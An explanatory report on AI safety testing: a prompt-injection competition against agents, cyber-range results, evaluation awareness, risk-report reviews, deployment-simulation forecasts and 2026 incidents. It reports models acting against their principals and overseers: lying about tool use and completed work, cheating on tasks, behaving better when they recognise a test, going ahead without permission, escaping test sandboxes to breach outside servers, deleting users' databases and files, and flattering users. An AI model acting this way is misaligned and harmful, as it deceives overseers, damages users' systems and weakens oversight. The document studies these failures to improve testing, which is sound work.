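Companies can find more attackers by opening the test to the public. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a competition held that spring, which they call the largest of its kind up to then. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations where an agent handled, for example, someone's records or money. They tried to make the agents break their operators' rules by leaking private data or making forbidden payments. Many attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read while doing its job.

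Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% in ten attempts and 97% in a hundred. Zou and colleagues later tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. For most of the forbidden actions, nearly all the models complied within 10 to 100 attempts.

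Like other red-team success rates, the one-in-30 figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in use, and participants could resubmit a trick that had worked. The other findings are more useful to developers. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a company that tests only its own ideas may miss a weakness that outsiders already know about. Larger and more capable models were not much harder to attack. The models are now obsolete and their successors may resist attacks better, but the competition showed that a few testers working for a few weeks could overlook many weaknesses.

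Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies and others are distributing models that outperform PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, with safeguards that people can consistently get around. If red teams tested those safeguards, either they missed the weaknesses or the developers released the models anyway. Only the first would be a failure of testing, and outsiders can't tell which happened unless developers publish what their red teams found. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for faster and broader screening for unknown risks before release, since a red team that looks only for harms on its list will miss the others.

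### The UK institute's hardest network

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

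AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate route in, and it followed many of the precautions security specialists recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

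*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Excluding that run was reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model, and counting it as a failure would still have left a success rate of 92%.

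A more serious fault was a setup mistake that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The 23 successes show what the models can do with the extra access, but not how often they would have succeeded without it, because it may have let them skip a difficult step.

The result is still informative despite the mistake, because the models still had to get from their starting point to control of the whole network. To do so they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone did not make the task easy. AISI could measure the effect by checking how many successful runs used the extra access and by repeating the test without it. Even one successful run that didn't use it would show that the models could manage without it.

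The test also had no defenders, which limits what its result shows. Authorised attacks on British and European banks are partly meant to test whether staff notice the intruder. Staff at a real company would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra in a typical run, but only 5 hours and 18 minutes in the fastest. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target, so testers who don't fully reset a network between runs will overestimate how well the later models do.

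Different tests of the same model can suggest different limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges graded easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones may be chance, or the graders may have misjudged what a model finds difficult. Zero Energy can now separate the best models only by how quickly and cheaply they finish, while Irregular's elite challenges can still show which is more capable.

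AISI's head said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Anyone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a clean result and learned nothing about the next model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. OpenAI rated the model Critical at launch, so the test supported the company's judgement and did not reveal a danger the company had missed.

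### Models that recognise the test

Testers usually can't expect a model to mistake a test for real use, because tests have recognisable features. The scenario is often too neat, the people in it have stock names, and a chance to do something terrible comes up implausibly early. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

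Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways, the first of which is to ask the model directly. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had models rate how likely each was to be a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it thinks about the question while working.

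Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of conversations between an automated tester and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This count misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. In the third method, researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. This can detect unspoken awareness, but the pattern may instead reflect something else that tests share, such as an artificial writing style.

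By 2026 evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was a serious enough problem to stop an assessment. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people want, without much more work. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

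A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r₁ in those, and misbehaves at rate r₂ in the rest. The testers will observe

r = a r₁ + (1 − a) r₂

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The observed rate is then 1%, a fifth of the rate in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. Testers could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but that would give the right answer only if the model mentioned a test whenever it suspected one and the remaining runs were otherwise typical. Those runs may well be atypical, since the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour are often the least believable.

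### Changing what the model believes

The formula matters only if r₁ and r₂ differ, and researchers have tried to test this by changing whether the model thinks it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They first trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the training also made the models mention being tested more often, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being tested. The researchers then altered the models' written reasoning, and covert actions became less common when it indicated a test and more common when it indicated real use.

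Anthropic instead suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Both experiments suggest that these models, at least, behave better when they recognise a test, and that ordinary test results are too favourable.

Critics can reply that suppressing an internal pattern changes more than one belief. It may make a model worse at thinking, and a model that no longer senses when something is odd may also miss when something is wrong. One way to check is to use a positive control. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add a harmless kind of note to its code only when it thought it was being tested. When they suppressed that awareness, using a pattern taken from the model before this training, the model went back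 to writing code as it would for a real user, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The method therefore works on at least one planted case, though awareness that arises by accident in training may be harder to remove.

Awareness can also make behaviour worse. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

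Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside company. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and they were online. A model that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back, so it can do real harm if it is mistaken, and a test can overstate how readily it would do harm knowingly.

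These incidents also show how hard it is to search test records for misbehaviour. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth while preparing records for METR, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding those four again is some evidence that the search worked, but it could still have missed many others.

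AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of its testing at the end of September, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions are necessary, but they make the test network less like the one an attacker would use, and may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

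### METR's doubts about a low rating

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is the most detailed public attempt by a developer to draw a conclusion about catastrophe from such tests. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from known faults is low. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, unnoticed faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. If they do, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Part of the evidence comes from positive controls, which are models that Anthropic trained to have faults. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

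METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

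The doubt about detection undermines the rating more than any single fault in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. The rating would then reduce the odds of high risk by only about a sixth. METR had to get most of its confidence from elsewhere. Limited capability is a good reason for confidence, but it becomes weaker as models improve, whereas evidence of good alignment might still apply to a more capable model. An evaluator relying on limited capability has to keep testing what models can do, and METR had already run out of tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities.

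The October review was brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that automates AI research and drew on much more private information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them doesn't show how much difference the extra access made.

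METR has also relied on evidence from after a model's release. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its confidence rested partly on the weeks the model had spent in public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). Using such evidence is sensible when judging a model already on the market, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release one.

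Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks even an auditor with complete access would have to rely on judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training made the models better behaved or taught them to do well on those tests.

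### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent in October. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

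Nobody can now find out whether that decision was right. If OpenAI had released the model, complaints from millions of users and the company's own monitoring would have shown how often it deceived people. When a developer withholds a model because of a test result, it also loses the evidence from public use that would have shown whether the test was accurate.

Researchers can compare test results with later behaviour only for models that passed, which distorts any attempt to measure how good the tests are. They can count the bad models that got through but not the good ones that a test wrongly stopped. A company could therefore make its record look perfect by rejecting every model that raised any doubt. Banks have the same problem when they assess credit scores, because they never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

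OpenAI could have partly remedied this by letting employees use the rejected model on low-risk work under close monitoring, or by replaying real requests through it and comparing the answers with its predecessor's. The decision to reject the model is already easier to defend because its honesty test score can be compared with its predecessor's. A score on such a test is hard to interpret on its own, but the public had already used the predecessor, so OpenAI knew roughly how its score related to its behaviour in practice. A worse score on the same test is a reason to expect worse behaviour, unless the new model was just worse at recognising the test and so behaved more naturally.

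The decision was also expensive, which makes it more credible than a safety claim that costs nothing. But OpenAI said it would work on making future models safer, and developers who know which tests a model failed can train the next one until it passes. To find out whether the new model is more honest or has only learned to pass the tests, someone outside the training team would have to keep a second set that the developers have never seen.

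## AI test results compared with behaviour in use

Once a company releases a model, it can compare how often the model misbehaves with real users with its test results. The most detailed comparison so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against real conversations.

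### Replaying old conversations

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. Software first removes identifying details from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Researchers then pick user messages from those conversations at random, delete GPT-5.2's reply to each one and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

The researchers then run an automated audit on the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the final list, they write fixed instructions for a grading model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the share it flags is the outcome.

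Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven covered content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

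### Whether misbehaviour rose or fell

OpenAI already had a set of difficult test prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covered nine of the 20 categories. Across three changes of model, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

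In five cases the simulation was right and the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, the chance of all five favouring the simulation would be 1 in 32. But three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. This is a weakness of the prompts, but because it explains three of the cases, the five are weaker evidence than five unrelated ones would be.

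A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

### How close the forecasts came

The typical forecast was reasonably close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show.

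| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses a browser tool to do sums but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. Lying about tools also tripled, and the forecast for that was almost exactly right.

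The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change, so each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared the two with a score that measures how surprising the outcome was under each forecast:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of flagged replies out of N. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

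A few common behaviours largely determined that average. The simulation's biggest improvement over the no-change forecast was for lying about tools. It did worse by about as much on invented facts, which it predicted would halve but which rose by a fifth. With invented facts excluded, it would have beaten the no-change forecast on average. It was more accurate than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories.

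The team also reported its own mistakes. In the registered analysis, it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the error weakened the team's case, so its disclosure is a reason to trust the figures, although OpenAI ran the whole comparison on its own models and data.

### Where the errors came from

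To find the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let R be the real rate, F the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, and S the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' messages again. Then

R / F = (R / S) × (S / F)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it shows how far the simulation differs from the real product. The second shows the effect of using conversations from an earlier period. This is much like rerunning a bank stress test with the recession that actually happened.

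Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from imperfect simulation. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search run today won't return the same results as a month ago.

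Rates of misbehaviour in use often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from users.

The comparison would also miss any error the grader makes equally often in the forecast and the outcome, because the same grader produces both. If it misses half of all lies in each, the two rates will still match. OpenAI had checked its graders earlier, but the backtest shows only that the simulation predicts what the grader will count.

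### Looking for unlisted faults

Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit showed that replaying conversations would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new faults. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would have found any new fault occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, but they assume that the audit never misses a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Positive controls with several unfamiliar faults would test that assumption.

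Replayed conversations seem to avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

### Simulating coding agents

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task, such as editing files or calling other services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those tasks on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

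They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judging model saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used this version before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in the simulation the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about 1 in 400 tasks. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

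That is the best evidence that the method works for agents, but it covers use inside one company, where staff often run the model at its highest effort. OpenAI warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The company also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. The American mortgage supervisor OFHEO had the opposite problem, since it left its model unchanged for years. OpenAI could solve its problem by keeping a copy of each old version of the simulation and running it until the outcomes are known.

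### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Users agreed to share them in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

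When tested on old conversations from WildChat, GPT-5.1 resorted to calculator hacking about as often as it had with real users, even though the models in those conversations didn't have this fault. In the main paper, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

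It did much worse on the faults most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed work. Errors in those six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little work by agents. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader can't easily tell that a model has hidden its doubts.

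Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and both methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. They offer two explanations for this agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults.

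The second explanation would make the agreement much less reassuring. Neither ranking has been compared with serious harm in use. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too and could share any such bias.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a model can do well with real users before release and still have a serious fault. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

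OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. It tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety checks concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company then gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

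Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

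The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The trial with users missed the sycophancy, even though it involved the right population, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

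Replaying conversations might not have prevented this. The 20 categories in the later study include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy in general, so detecting it would have depended largely on the open-ended audit. After release, OpenAI also looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. This method might also have missed the problem, because a flattering model may improve the user's mood.

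### Incidents in 2026 and the tests before them

Four days after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer reported that the model had deleted a live database, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes separate complaints from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the model had finished the task.

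OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that the model had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said this most often happened when users gave the model full access and turned off the protections that confine it. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

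The system card had clearly warned of this kind of behaviour. In one case from internal use, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The card also advised users to supervise the model during long coding tasks. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, also mentions the company's earlier warnings.

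In a test built to measure whether models overwrite users' work while coding, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly below its predecessor. The simulation and the records of internal use therefore gave a better warning than this test, but they didn't reveal the mix-up over home folders. Nobody can compare the forecast rate with the incidents without knowing how many tasks outside users ran.

A more serious incident happened inside OpenAI that month. During internal hacking tests, two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, got out of their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research model did most of this. The product itself wasn't at fault, but the harm was real, and earlier test runs had shown the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team had seen agents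 reach the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided not to stop the test.

METR (2026) had reported on 26 June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden information about the answers. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported similar misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. The Hugging Face breach weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI detected the early signs but did not prevent the breach, as staff let the tests continue.

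OpenAI has since built a test based on the breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a positive control, because it took part in the real breach and also went beyond its target in the test. This makes GPT-6 Astra's result of zero more informative than such results usually are, at least for situations like the one in the test.

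In another case, a coding agent deleted a start-up's entire database in nine seconds. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a trial copy. The agent's account is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it is true.

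| Fault or incident | Had an earlier test shown it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | No test measured it, but some testers noticed something wrong |
| GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, 2025 | No, but a replay run afterwards found it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions, 2026 | Simulation and internal use showed similar overstepping |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Yes, agents had already escaped in earlier test runs |
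| Start-up's deleted database, 2026 | Unclear |

These cases, like the exercises before Katrina and Fukushima, are included because something went wrong, so they can't show how often test warnings come true. A warning that a model "goes beyond the user's intent" is also broad enough to fit many accidents.

### Rare failures, new abilities and determined users

OpenAI estimates that the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example, which could still go unnoticed in the audit.

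Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling, as statisticians do with other rare events. That could extend the range for faults that old conversations can trigger. It wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new ability, because people seldom keep asking a model for things it can't do. The releases in the backtest were fairly similar to one another, so the results provide little evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do.

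The method also misses most determined misuse. A replay keeps the user's messages fixed, so it can't show how a real attacker would change each request after reading the previous reply. The ChatGPT sample also left out temporary chats and files. It excluded people who had refused to let OpenAI use their data, as someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to do.

Forecasts of catastrophic acts still can't be checked against behaviour in use. OpenAI's most serious category of misconduct in coding covers actions that are part of a wider plan against the user's or company's interests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, only artificial tests had triggered this category. The backtest shows that replay can forecast fairly common and mostly mild faults in ordinary chat, but it may not work for a model that hides its plans.

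Detecting such a model would depend heavily on its written reasoning, which the graders use to recognise deception. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's conduct is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so warnings could have fallen partly because the graders miss more misbehaviour. METR had already written in June that seeing far fewer faults in later models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.
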